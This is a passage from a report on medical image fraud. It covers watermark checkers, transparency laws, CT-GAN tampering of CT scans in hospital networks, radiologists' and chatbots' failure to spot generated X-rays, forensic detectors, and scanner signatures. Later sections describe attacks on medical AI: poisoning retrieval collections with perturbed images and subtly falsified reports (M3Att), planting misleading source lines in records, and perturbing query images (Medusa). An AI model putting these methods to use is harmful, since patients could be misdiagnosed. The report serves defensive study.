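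Businesses can build the image check into their own software. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, says the service returns separate results for the manifest and the watermark and gives no overall verdict. If another company's editor has signed an OpenAI picture without declaring that AI was used, the manifest result is "not detected", even though a separate field shows that a valid manifest exists. Software that reads only the manifest result will record a missing manifest and miss the conflict with the watermark.

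OpenAI does not offer its higher usage limits for commercial fraud prevention, so insurers can use the service only within the default limits.

Google's checker, the SynthID Detector, is broader. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces that the detector, previously limited to testers, is opening to everyone. It covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. People can also check for the watermark in Gemini, Search and Chrome. SecurityBrief reports that Google says it has marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

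Google offers businesses a separate Content Detection API, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google lists detecting insurance fraud as one of its uses. The API examines noise patterns and other traces in the pixels, and it also covers popular models from other companies. A positive result may therefore be a forensic judgement rather than a decoded watermark, so an insurer should ask for the API's false-alarm rate on documents.

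### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Wu and colleagues report that the obligations took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Both dates have passed. Article 50 also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, but it does not require camera makers to add marks.

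The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 that sets out how to comply. Google announced on 24 July that it was signing (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*), and OpenAI has signed too. The code does not require watermarks in computer code or in text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, which would exempt the text of many receipts and laboratory reports.

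California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, sets three dates:

- **2 August 2026:** Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and offer a free public tool that detects it.
- **1 January 2027:** Large online platforms must check for standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly strip it.
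- **1 January 2028:** Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must offer a hidden disclosure in captured content and switch it on by default, where technically feasible.

Compliance with the first duty has been patchy. Indicator examined thirteen companies and found that seven had no dedicated public detection tool, apparently in breach of the law. The duty on cameras will take longer to matter because it covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 onwards. Most of the photographs that insurers receive in 2028 will still come from older phones.

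## CT scans altered inside a hospital network

Phones and cameras are only starting to sign their pictures. Medical scanners have had a standard format for digital signatures since 2001, but hospitals have made little use of it. A CT (computed tomography) scan is a stack of X-ray slices, often several hundred, that show the body in three dimensions. Someone can add or remove signs of cancer in a real patient's scan by changing a small part of the stack.

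### The route from scanner to reader

A scan usually passes through these stages:

1. A technician runs the scanner from a workstation, typically a Windows PC. The workstation saves the slices in DICOM, the standard file format and transfer protocol for medical images.
2. The workstation sends them over the hospital's network to a central archive, known as a PACS (picture archiving and communication system).
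3. A radiologist opens the scan on another computer, sometimes at home. An AI tool may also fetch it from the archive.
4. The radiologist's report goes to the doctor who ordered the scan.

Someone could alter a CT scan on the scanner's workstation, on the network, in the archive or in the program that displays it. Controlling the archive gives an attacker access to every scan, whereas controlling one radiologist's computer gives access only to the scans opened on it. Patients also carry scans between hospitals on discs, so a patient who wants a disability payment could alter their own.

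*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) cites studies from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of medical image archives open to the internet. The number grew over time.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested a working hospital's network with the hospital's permission. In 30 seconds, they connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the rest of the network. They then scanned a medical dummy. The workstation sent the scan twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but carried the data in readable form. The small computer could therefore intercept and change scans before any radiologist saw them.

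### How CT-GAN adds or removes a tumour

The same team built CT-GAN, a program that alters scans automatically. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes and another learns to tell them from real examples. The program works on one small cube of the scan at a time:

1. It chooses a site in the lung, cuts out a cube and rescales it to 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a side.
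2. It blanks out the middle of the cube, 16 voxels a side.
3. A network fills the hole to fit the surrounding tissue. To add cancer, the program uses a network trained on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres wide. To remove cancer, it uses one trained on tiny benign nodules.
4. It restores the original scale, adds noise to hide the blur from rescaling, and blends the cube back into the scan.

Blending sets each voxel to Wg + (1 − W)r, where g is the generated value, r is the original value, and the weight W shrinks towards the edge of the cube. The new tissue therefore fades into the original without a visible border.

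This care makes the tampering harder to detect. When Mirsky and colleagues had software simply paste real nodules into ten healthy scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong noise.

### The reader tests of 2019

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 lung scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. CT-GAN had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. A screening tool that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 read the same scans. The radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for alterations in 20 more scans, half of them altered. The table shows how often the alteration succeeded:

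| Reader | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, not warned | 89 of 90 readings | 81 of 90 readings |
| Screening tool | 30 of 30 scans | 26 of 30 scans |
| Radiologists, warned | 60% or 70% | 87% or 90% |

Each cell in the last row has two figures, the lower from the paper's introduction and the higher from its results section. The paper states that the screening tool misdiagnosed every altered patient, but its detailed counts show that the tool still found cancer in four of the scans with removals. The often-quoted rate of 94% for removals in the unwarned test is higher than the 90% in the table, probably because it counts nodules instead of patients.

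Poor reading doesn't explain these results, because on the 20 unaltered scans the radiologists never diagnosed cancer in a healthy patient and missed it in only one of 30 readings. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The warning helped more with added cancers than with removed ones, probably because a removal leaves nothing suspicious to look at. Warned radiologists were 61% accurate on additions and 39% accurate on removals. They also called genuine nodules fake and had little confidence in their answers. A hospital that relied on warnings would probably catch some fakes but also doubt real tumours.

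The study had only three readers and the warned test was small, so the exact percentages are less informative than the size of the effect. The effect is too large to be due to chance.

### What newer generators can do

CT-GAN is now old technology. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, to remove and insert lung nodules. They showed two radiologists 40 small cubes of lung tissue, half real and half with a nodule removed. The radiologists knew that some were synthetic but were right only about 57% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. The cubes gave them less context than a full scan would, so the result doesn't show that they would miss such a removal in ordinary work.

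The team examined Sybil, an AI tool that estimates a patient's six-year risk of lung cancer from a single CT scan. They inserted the same malignant nodule at more than 5,000 positions in one patient's lungs. Sybil's risk estimate rose sharply when the nodule was at one site in the base of the lung, rose less at a site near the lung's outer lining, and did not rise at a third. In many patients with confirmed cancer, the nodules contributed almost nothing to the estimate, so removing them would have changed little. An attack on Sybil would not always work, but only because Sybil also overlooks some real tumours.

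Realistic edits are also possible in other kinds of scan. *LesionStudio* (2026) tested emission tomography, which shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. A physician's ratings separated 30 inserted lesions from real ones no better than chance (AUC 49%). Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors controlled by written instructions can add or remove lesions in two-dimensional medical images, which requires much less skill than building a tool like CT-GAN.

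There is little evidence that anyone has harmed patients this way. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* and found a significant lack of studies connecting medical deepfakes to clinical harm. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because successful alterations would be hard to notice.

### Detecting an altered scan

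Forensic methods for photographs don't transfer easily to CT. Hospitals don't usually compress CT scans, so there are few JPEG traces to examine. A CT scanner also computes its picture from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise that a camera test would look for. Mirsky and colleagues found that a method based on camera sensor patterns did not work on their altered scans without adaptation.

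Retraining a detector on altered scans greatly improves its accuracy. For *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) made 8,577 altered lung CT samples with three generators. A detector trained on ordinary images was about 50% accurate on them, even though the team gave it the region to examine. After retraining on samples from one generator, it was more than 90% accurate on samples from each of the others.

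Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, designed a detector for a particular difficulty of CT, which is that an edit occupies a tiny part of a very large file. HexMIL cuts each slice into small overlapping squares, and a network turns square n into a list of numbers, hₙ. It then describes the slice as

φ = Σ αₙhₙ

where the learned weights αₙ add up to 1. A suspicious square gets a large weight, so hundreds of normal squares don't drown it out. A second set of weights combines 32 slices into a block in the same way, and the scan's score is that of its most suspicious block. With plain averages instead of learned weights, the AUC in a comparison of simplified versions fell from 86.7% to 74.9%.

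The full detector had an average AUC of 92.0% on generators it had not trained on. The next best method averaged 82.9%, and TruFor, the photograph detector described earlier, averaged 80.3% after retraining. HexMIL's lowest score was 84.2%, when it was trained on CT-GAN's alterations and tested on a diffusion model's. A hospital would face the same mismatch if its detector had been trained on the 2019 attack and an attacker used a diffusion model.

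HexMIL's lead over TruFor may be smaller than reported. Zingarini and colleagues, who include two of TruFor's designers, also retrained TruFor on samples from one generator and tested it on another. For one pair of generators, it caught 95.9% of altered scans at a 1% false-alarm rate, which implies an AUC of at least 95%. Pontorno and colleagues report an AUC of 84.0% for the same pair. The difference probably comes from how each team trained and tested TruFor. Both teams used chest scans from a single collection, so neither result shows how well a detector would work on another hospital's scanners.

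Removed nodules remain particularly hard to detect. Pontorno and colleagues note that an earlier detector, which needed no labelled fakes, worked well on added nodules but struggled with removed ones because the new tissue is statistically very close to healthy lung.

For MRI (magnetic resonance imaging), Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *The K-Space Signature*, look for traces of the scanner itself. They convert a scan V into its component frequencies, F(V), and compute

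S = ln(1 + |F(V)|²) − A

where A is the average of the first term over many real scans. Subtracting A removes most of the anatomy that all brains share, leaving traces of the scanner or generator. A network that reads S separated real from wholly synthetic scans with over 99% accuracy, and with up to 93% when the real scans came from unfamiliar scanner models. These experiments did not include local edits. An added tumour would leave nearly all of the scanner's traces in place, so the method might well accept the altered scan as real.

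As with the laboratory reports, most flags would be false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a hospital that makes 50,000 CT scans a year would have to recheck about 500 genuine scans, and would probably find very few altered ones, if any.

### What a signature at the scanner would expose

An altered scan shows a real patient and comes from a real machine, and its anatomy and almost all its noise are genuine. Checking the scan's origin therefore does not expose the change, though the same check might expose a wholly generated X-ray. The reliable way to detect the change is to compare the scan with a record of its exact contents made at capture.

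DICOM provides for such a record. The part of the standard on security, *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), published by the US trade association NEMA, describes a signature that a scanner can add to every file it creates. Software can use the signature throughout the file's life to check that nobody has altered the pixels. Like the laboratory's signature in the potassium example, it would expose any change that CT-GAN made to a signed slice, but only if the archive, the radiologist's viewing program or the AI tool runs the check.

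NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) includes another signature, for the technician or physician who approves a scan. It confirms that the pixels are the ones that person saw. If someone altered the scan before approval, this signature would authenticate the altered version.

Encrypted transfer protects the scan while it moves. DICOM has supported TLS, the protocol that secures websites, since 2000. With TLS set up properly, a device like the one in the hospital test could not read the scan or change it unnoticed. The two protections cover different places:

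| Where the change happens | Encrypted transfer | Scanner's signature |
|---|---|---|
| On the scanner's workstation, before signing | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Between the scanner and the archive | Exposed | Exposed |
| In the archive | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Inside the viewing program, after the check | Not exposed | Not exposed |

An attacker could realistically compromise a scanner. Mirsky and colleagues cite published weaknesses in CT scanners, including passwords built permanently into the software, and say that scanners rarely receive updates. An attacker who altered the slices before they were signed would get a valid signature on a false scan, much as Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign a fake image of a flying pug.

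Older scanners cannot sign their scans. One proposal is to attach a small computer to the scanner that signs each scan on its way to the archive. This leaves the cable between the scanner and that computer unprotected, and Mirsky and colleagues put their own device at almost the same point in the network.

The standard is also permissive. According to NEMA, each site decides how to issue and check certificates, and timestamps are optional. Signers may still use MD5 and SHA-1, old hash functions for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. This weakness makes them poor choices for records that have to last for years, although it does not let an attacker create a different file with the same hash as a scan that a hospital has already signed.

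An attacker can also delete the signature. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that this works wherever signed and unsigned scans circulate together, because a missing signature is not suspicious there. A hospital could guard against this by rejecting unsigned files from any scanner that normally signs, or by keeping the original hashes on a separate server. A watermark is harder to remove, but it changes the pixels, which is usually unacceptable in a diagnostic image. There was also no standard for medical watermarks when Eichelberg and colleagues wrote.

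### How widely hospitals use these protections

The available evidence is old but consistent. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that they had never seen signatures in use, although some archive suppliers offered them. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not encrypt traffic within their archive networks because doing so was "not common practice".

A year later, Eichelberg and colleagues found that very few scanners could encrypt or sign, and that hospitals did not commonly use either protection for routine work on their internal networks. Neither paper surveyed hospitals, so neither gives a percentage for use, which may have grown since 2020.

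Eichelberg and colleagues give two reasons for the slow uptake. Hospitals have little incentive to ask for signatures while most of their equipment can't use them, so few do, and manufacturers have little reason to add the feature. Hospitals also lacked a practical way to issue and renew certificates for machines from many different manufacturers. An older article, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, named the lack of a shared system of keys as an obstacle to signing reports. Eichelberg and colleagues expected manufacturers to add security features once hospitals required them for purchase, but thought the certificate problem would need a new standard first.

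## X-rays made by ChatGPT

An altered CT scan starts from a real examination, so a record made at the scanner can expose the change. An X-ray from an image generator may have no such record, because there may have been no patient or scanner. Making one also takes much less skill than breaking into a hospital network, because a person only has to describe the injury to a chatbot and ask for a picture.

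### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

Tordjman (2026) and colleagues, in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, tested whether radiologists could recognise such pictures. The journal *Radiology* published the study in March 2026. The 17 readers came from 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years of experience. They read two sets of X-rays:

- 154 images of various parts of the body, half of them real and half made with GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT
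- 110 chest X-rays, half of them real and half made with RoentGen, a generator that Stanford researchers built for this purpose

The radiologists first rated the quality of each image in the ChatGPT set and gave a diagnosis, without knowing what the study was about. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) then reported unprompted that some images were AI-generated. The other ten did not raise the possibility, though each had read 77 fake X-rays.

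Once the radiologists knew that the set contained fakes, they sorted real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. The average on the RoentGen set was 70%. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the society that publishes the journal, gives a range of 62% to 78% for that set. The study's abstract gives the same two figures as the limits of a confidence interval, so the release may have reported the interval as the range.

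Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. Seventeen readers are too few to rule out a modest effect of experience, but a larger study from the University of Edinburgh didn't find one either. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that the study's 182 radiologists recognised 75.0% of 20 synthetic images and 83.4% of ten real ones. Readers in Tordjman's study were equally confident about real and fake images, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026), so a hospital can't count on its radiologists hesitating over a fake.

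Tordjman describes the fakes as looking "too perfect", with very smooth bones, straight spines, symmetrical lungs and evenly patterned blood vessels. Fractures were clean and often affected only one side of the bone. These signs are reasons to look again, but they are weak proof, since a child's greenstick fracture also breaks only one side. They were also seen in images GPT-4o made in 2025, and newer generators may not produce them.

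### Asking a chatbot whether an X-ray is real

The team gave the same task to four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% (57% in the press release). On the RoentGen set, accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%. No model caught every fake in either set.

GPT-4o thus failed to recognise some of its own pictures. A chatbot that receives an upload has no list of the images it has drawn for other people, so it has to judge from the pixels, and a model can draw an X-ray without being able to identify the traces this leaves in the image. A user who asks ChatGPT "did you make this?" therefore gets only the model's opinion unless the system also checks separately for OpenAI's manifest or watermark. However, the OpenAI models' lead on this set suggests that they picked up something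 characteristic of GPT-4o's pictures.

In automated intake, a model usually reads an image together with a record, and the record can matter more than the image. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on real medical images and AI-edited copies, changing one line of the accompanying record. When that line gave an AI editing tool as the source, the share of real images the models accepted fell by about 61 percentage points on average. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, went from accepting 97.6% of real chest X-rays to accepting none. Naming a hospital as the source could make fakes harder for models to catch. On children's chest X-rays, Gemini 3 Flash caught 19% of the fakes with an ordinary record and 12% when the record named a hospital.

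If a hospital's own system adds a line to a record saying that an image is AI-edited, a model should probably believe it. But a claimant can also type "Source: Hospital", and the model can't tell which of them wrote the line. Telling MedGemma to ignore the line corrected its answers on only 17.2% of the chest X-rays it had wrongly rejected.

Chiu and colleagues did better with a procedure in which a second model replaces the value of any line that could settle the question by itself with "Unknown", and the question is then repeated. A separate reading of the image alone then helps decide the verdict. This corrected 99.2% of the same cases. All were real images, though, so a model that accepted nearly everything would also have scored well. The result shows that the procedure removes the text's influence, but not that the model can then detect fakes.

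### Starting from a real X-ray

Tordjman's ChatGPT images came from a generator that is now old. In July 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They began with 320 real chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. Each generator made two imitations of each X-ray. The first used only a text description of the patient's age, sex and findings. The second used the same text plus a normal X-ray from another person of the same sex and similar age, to which the generator had to add the disease.

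Four radiologists then judged all 1,600 images one at a time. They knew that some might be synthetic but not how many. The table shows the share of fakes they caught:

| Generator | Text only | Text and a normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |

They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. Starting from a real X-ray probably helps because the ribs, posture and image grain are already plausible, so the generator only has to add the disease. Collapsed lungs were the easiest fakes to catch, perhaps because they depend on a very fine line at the lung's edge.

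The paper's counts for a follow-up test imply that the least experienced of the four radiologists, with four years in practice, caught only 15 of the 320 X-rays edited by gpt-image-2, whereas the other three caught between 95 and 146. Four radiologists are too few to show whether experience or temperament explains the gap.

Four fifths of the images were synthetic, far more than in a clinic. Yet the radiologists called only about 38% of them fake, so they evidently expected a more ordinary mixture and might well flag fewer in daily work. If their rates for gpt-image-2's edited X-rays carried over to 10,000 images with 100 fakes, they would flag 30 fakes and about 750 genuine X-rays, so one flag in 26 would be right. A radiologist's acceptance of an image would lower the odds that it was forged by only about a quarter.

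In the follow-up, each radiologist saw the edited X-rays they had missed, paired with real X-rays showing the same disease, and had to pick the fake in each pair. They chose correctly 79.1% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84.4% for the Gemini model. The improvement over the rates in the table is smaller than it looks, because the radiologists knew that one X-ray in each pair was fake and would have been right 50% of the time by guessing. Clinics also seldom have such a pair to compare.

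Wang and colleagues warn that someone could turn their own normal chest X-ray into false evidence of illness. If the hospital still has the original, comparing the two images could expose this. Two separate X-rays of the same person differ in posture and breathing, so ribs that line up almost exactly would be suspicious.

### Detectors built for medical images

The company AI or Not announced that the detector it sells caught all the fake X-rays in a test, with an overall accuracy of 95%. If the test had equal numbers of real and fake images, as Tordjman's did, the detector must also have flagged about a tenth of the real ones as fake.

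University researchers have published more demanding tests, though not on Tordjman's images. The closest match is MedForge, a detector with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs altered by ten image editors, including one from OpenAI. It was 99.2% accurate on test images from the same collection. When the team left four editors out of the training, including OpenAI's and Google's, it was still 93.9% accurate.

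The same detector did much worse in a later test by two members of the team. Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, ran it on 2,000 clean images and 2,000 damaged by resizing, printing and rescanning, or screen capture. It accepted only 53.8% of the genuine clean images and 22.1% of the genuine damaged ones. They then let the detector study its mistakes on labelled examples, write itself notes and build small image-analysis tools, keeping only the changes that passed a test on other images. The improved detector caught 86.4% of clean fakes and accepted 89.3% of genuine clean images, but it still rejected about four in ten genuine damaged ones, accepting 58.8%.

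In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) built a simpler detector for fully synthetic chest X-rays. They trained it on images from one research generator and tested it on 5,000 from another. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on genuine X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The detector caught 93.5% of the fakes and flagged 4.8% of the genuine images. No radiologist in Wang's study came close to that accuracy.

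The detector did much worse when conditions changed. After JPEG compression at quality 75, it flagged 82.0% of genuine X-rays as fake. Setting a new threshold on compressed images cut that to 6.5%, but the detector then caught only 48.6% of fakes. With the original threshold, it also flagged 59.4% of 957 genuine X-rays from an Indiana collection. Many of the photograph detectors described earlier made the opposite error after compression, accepting almost everything as genuine. An insurer therefore can't assume which kind of error a detector will make on resaved files, and needs to test it on genuine X-rays that arrived by the same route as its claims.

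### Watermarks and signatures at capture

Tordjman and colleagues recommend invisible watermarks that embed ownership or identity data in the image, and cryptographic signatures, linked to the technologist, that the equipment attaches automatically at capture. Both would mark genuine X-rays, whereas ChatGPT's watermark marks images that it made or edited. An invented X-ray would lack the hospital's mark, but a missing mark can't yet identify a fake because nearly all genuine X-rays lack one too.

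Signatures therefore help only if the recipient has a rule for images that lack them. Shahriyar and colleagues tried such a rule in a small registry that records whether outside evidence for a claimed examination is verified, unsupported or unknown. The registry rejected every X-ray submitted as a clinical record without such evidence, but still accepted openly synthetic ones for training AI models. This was more a demonstration than a test, because it used only eight X-rays and the rule rejects unsupported claims by definition. When the team added pixel checks for examinations that the registry had already verified, the number accepted fell from four out of four to two. When records moved between collections, carelessly written import software marked missing verification fields as trusted, whereas software that checked hashes left them as "unknown".

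### An X-ray in an insurance claim

Suppose a man files an insurance claim for a broken wrist and uploads a JPEG X-ray that ChatGPT generated. His local hospital signs every X-ray at capture, and the insurer's software verifies signatures. If the software processes unsigned images as usual, the insurer pays him, and the hospital's signatures don't prevent the fraud.

If the insurer refuses unsigned images instead, it stops the fraudulent claimant but also many honest ones. The hospital's signature covers only the original DICOM file, and a claimant may have only a JPEG from a patient website or a phone photograph of the doctor's screen, neither of which would pass the check.

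The workable rule is to check unsigned images further, and the best check is to request the X-ray from the hospital rather than analyze the pixels. The insurer asks for the date and place of the examination and, with the claimant's consent, contacts the hospital using details it found independently. An invented X-ray doesn't come from an examination, so the hospital won't have it. This check would work even if no hospital signed its images, so the main benefit of signatures is to reduce the number of requests. If 100 of 10,000 claims included invented X-rays and half of the genuine images were signed, the insurer would make 5,050 requests instead of 10,000, and these would cover all the invented X-rays.

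A valid signature doesn't rule out other frauds. The claimant could send a friend's signed X-ray, or his own from an old accident, so the signature has to cover the patient's name and the date, and the insurer has to compare both with the claim. If a dishonest clinic submits the claim, it may control the X-ray machine, the signing key and the archive, and would confirm its own forgery. The insurer would then need an examination elsewhere. Even a real, recent fracture may be unrelated to the accident in the claim.

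### An X-ray that a patient brings

Suppose a woman with chest pain shows a clinic an X-ray on her phone, taken at a hospital abroad, and an AI tool reports a collapsed lung. Most patients like her have no reason to deceive anyone, so a fake is much less likely than in the insurance claim. But a wrong decision could do more harm. Dismissing a genuine X-ray may delay urgent treatment, and trusting a fake may lead to a needless chest tube.

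Wu and colleagues advise clinicians to verify the source of an outside image and compare it with the patient's history before acting on it. They also suggest linking diagnostic images to authenticated devices, health records and the archive's logs. A hospital abroad may not answer for days, but the clinic can examine the woman and take a new X-ray within minutes, exposing her to a small dose of radiation. The new X-ray also shows the current state of her lungs, which an image from last week can't show even with a valid signature. Her phone picture can still move her up the queue, provided the software labels it as unverified and doesn't file it among the clinic's own examinations.

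A new X-ray can't replace an old one when a doctor needs to know what has changed. If a patient has a spot on the lung, the doctor may want to know whether it was there two years ago, because a spot that hasn't grown is less worrying. A false earlier X-ray showing the same spot could lead to the conclusion that a biopsy was unnecessary, whether a doctor or an AI tool compares the images. The clinic has to obtain the earlier image from the hospital that took it and, until it arrives, plan the patient's care as if there were no earlier X-ray.

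## Plausible false records in medical retrieval

A clinic that doubts the X-ray on a patient's phone can take a new one. It has less reason to doubt the X-rays its AI system retrieves for comparison, because they come from a collection of past cases that the clinic chose to trust. A false report in that collection can also do more damage than a single forged upload, since the system may retrieve it for every patient whose X-ray looks similar.

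### How an image retrieves a report

The retrieval systems described earlier match a written question with written passages. Medical systems can match images instead:

1. The hospital fills a collection with pairs, each made up of an image and the report a doctor wrote about it.
2. An image encoder, the counterpart of the embedding model for text, turns every image into a vector.
3. When a doctor submits a new image, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system picks the entries whose images have the closest vectors, often between one and five.
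4. A model that reads both images and text receives the new image, the doctor's question and the retrieved entries, and writes an answer or a draft report.

In step 3, the system retrieves an entry based on its image alone. The entry's report then influences the answer, so an attacker can work on the image and the report separately.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues found in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that retrieval of this kind raised GPT-4o's accuracy on yes/no questions about one set of chest X-rays from about 84% to 95%.

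### False reports within the range of clinical doubt

The same team built M3Att, an attack that poisons such a collection. They used five public datasets, two of chest X-rays and three of microscope images of tissue, and added 40 false entries to each collection, less than 1% of the total. The attacker in their scenario doesn't know what doctors will ask and can't see inside the model, but does have a sample of similar images.

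Each false entry contains a real medical image with changes too slight to notice. The changes move the image's vector closer to those of a group of typical images, so it becomes a near match for many patients. In one example, the changes raised the share of queries that returned the image in the top five results from 0.01% to 5%.

The report in each entry starts as a real one, which a language model rewrites in the same style. It shifts one or more of three things:

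- **Severity:** a "massive" finding becomes "moderate", or a normal one becomes slightly suspicious.
- **Diagnosis:** one disease becomes another that looks similar and is about as common. Viral pneumonia might become fluid in the lungs.
- **Urgency:** advice to do a CT scan immediately becomes advice to check again in six months, or a harmless finding gains a warning that cancer is possible.

One of the original reports describes a normal chest X-ray with a heart of normal size. The false version describes a mildly enlarged heart, slightly prominent blood vessels and faint shadows at the base of both lungs. These are all common findings, and doctors can reasonably disagree about mild cases. However, the false version also mentions a "mild bony abnormality" without naming a bone, which a careful radiologist might query.

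Two doctoral students in medicine tried to pick out the false reports in a pool of 200. When two were false, their average F1 score was 0.087, which is what a reader would score by flagging 21 reports and catching one of the two. When 20 were false, the average rose to 0.486. Some of that rise comes from the larger share of false reports, since flagging all 200 would score 0.02 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. The students evidently had some ability to tell false reports from real ones, but far too little to clean a collection by hand. Experienced radiologists with the X-rays in front of them might do better.

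### What the false reports did to the answers

The next table compares the system's answers using the clean and poisoned collections when it retrieved only the closest entry with the SigLIP encoder. In the columns for questions and tissue, a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The column for written reports gives the percentage of reports that a panel of other models judged factually consistent with the doctor's report.

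| Model | Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | Written reports, IU-XRay | Tissue type, MHIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9 → 89.1 | 71.4 → 63.4 | 79.1 → 74.4 | 74.4 → 55.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 91.8 → 91.0 | 81.0 → 73.0 | 84.8 → 81.7 | 67.0 → 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.6 → 77.0 | 55.6 → 48.0 | 85.7 → 79.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.1 → 48.2 | 61.9 → 55.0 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 70.7 → 53.0 |
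| LLaVA-Med | 48.8 → 44.7 | 11.1 → 11.2 | 84.8 → 68.4 | 78.0 → 65.6 |

Many of the effects are small. GPT-5 Chat lost less than one point on the yes/no questions, with ordinary accuracy falling from 95.9% to 95.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't tell the tissue types apart even with clean data, so its score had no room to fall. LLaVA-Med did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, whether the data was clean or not. Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78% across their main tests, apparently in percentage points.

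The averages understate the effect on affected patients, because most queries retrieved a genuine entry. With another encoder, CLIP, a false entry ranked first for about a third of queries on the IU-XRay collection. For queries that retrieved a false entry, GPT-4o's yes/no score on that collection was 61.5, compared with an average of 89.6 with clean data. GPT-5 Chat scored 87.4, compared with 93.9.

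GPT-5 Chat scored 88.3 on the same questions without retrieval, so a false report roughly cancelled the benefit of retrieval but did little further harm. On CRC100k, a set of colorectal tissue images, GPT-4o scored 46.7 without retrieval, 93.3 with clean retrieval and 0 when it retrieved a false entry. It probably relied almost completely on the retrieved label.

Many systems retrieve several entries at a time, which makes them more likely to include a false one but also gives the model genuine reports to compare with it. The main tests don't show which effect is larger. All five models are now old, so the scores are better evidence of how the attack works than of how well current systems would resist it.

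### Filters that look for odd entries

The team tried seven filters on the IU-XRay collection with the CLIP encoder. The first three remove entries from the collection in advance, and the other four act at the moment of retrieval. The percentages are the share of queries that still retrieved a false entry:

| Filter removes | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.6% | 75.9% |
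| Near-duplicate or unusual images | 30.9% | 72.9% |
| Near-duplicate or unusual texts | 33.3% | 75.9% |
| Pairs whose image and text match poorly | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| Texts with unlikely wording | 30.7% | 74.1% |
| Entries unlike the others retrieved | 29.6% | 74.1% |
| Suspiciously close matches | 25.2% | 70.4% |
| Weak matches | 32.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing image with text helped most in the top five, probably because it was the only filter that checked the relationship the attack had falsified. It still left a false entry in more than half of the results. The test is crude because the vector for a whole report changes very little when "normal heart size" becomes "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart).

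The other six look for entries that are unusual in some way, but M3Att's entries are designed to be typical. A stricter filter of this sort might remove real reports of rare diseases before it removed the false reports. None of the seven verifies that a hospital issued the report.

### Medusa changes the question instead

An attacker who can't add anything to the collection may still control the image that a patient or clinic submits. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the query image so that the system retrieved the wrong reports from an unaltered collection.

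The researchers built one collection of 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal reports, and another of the same size for oedema (fluid in the tissues). The system compared an X-ray's vector directly with the reports' vectors and retrieved the five closest reports. The researchers then altered 100 X-rays that the system had correctly treated as normal, and counted an attack as successful if the final answer gave the false diagnosis.

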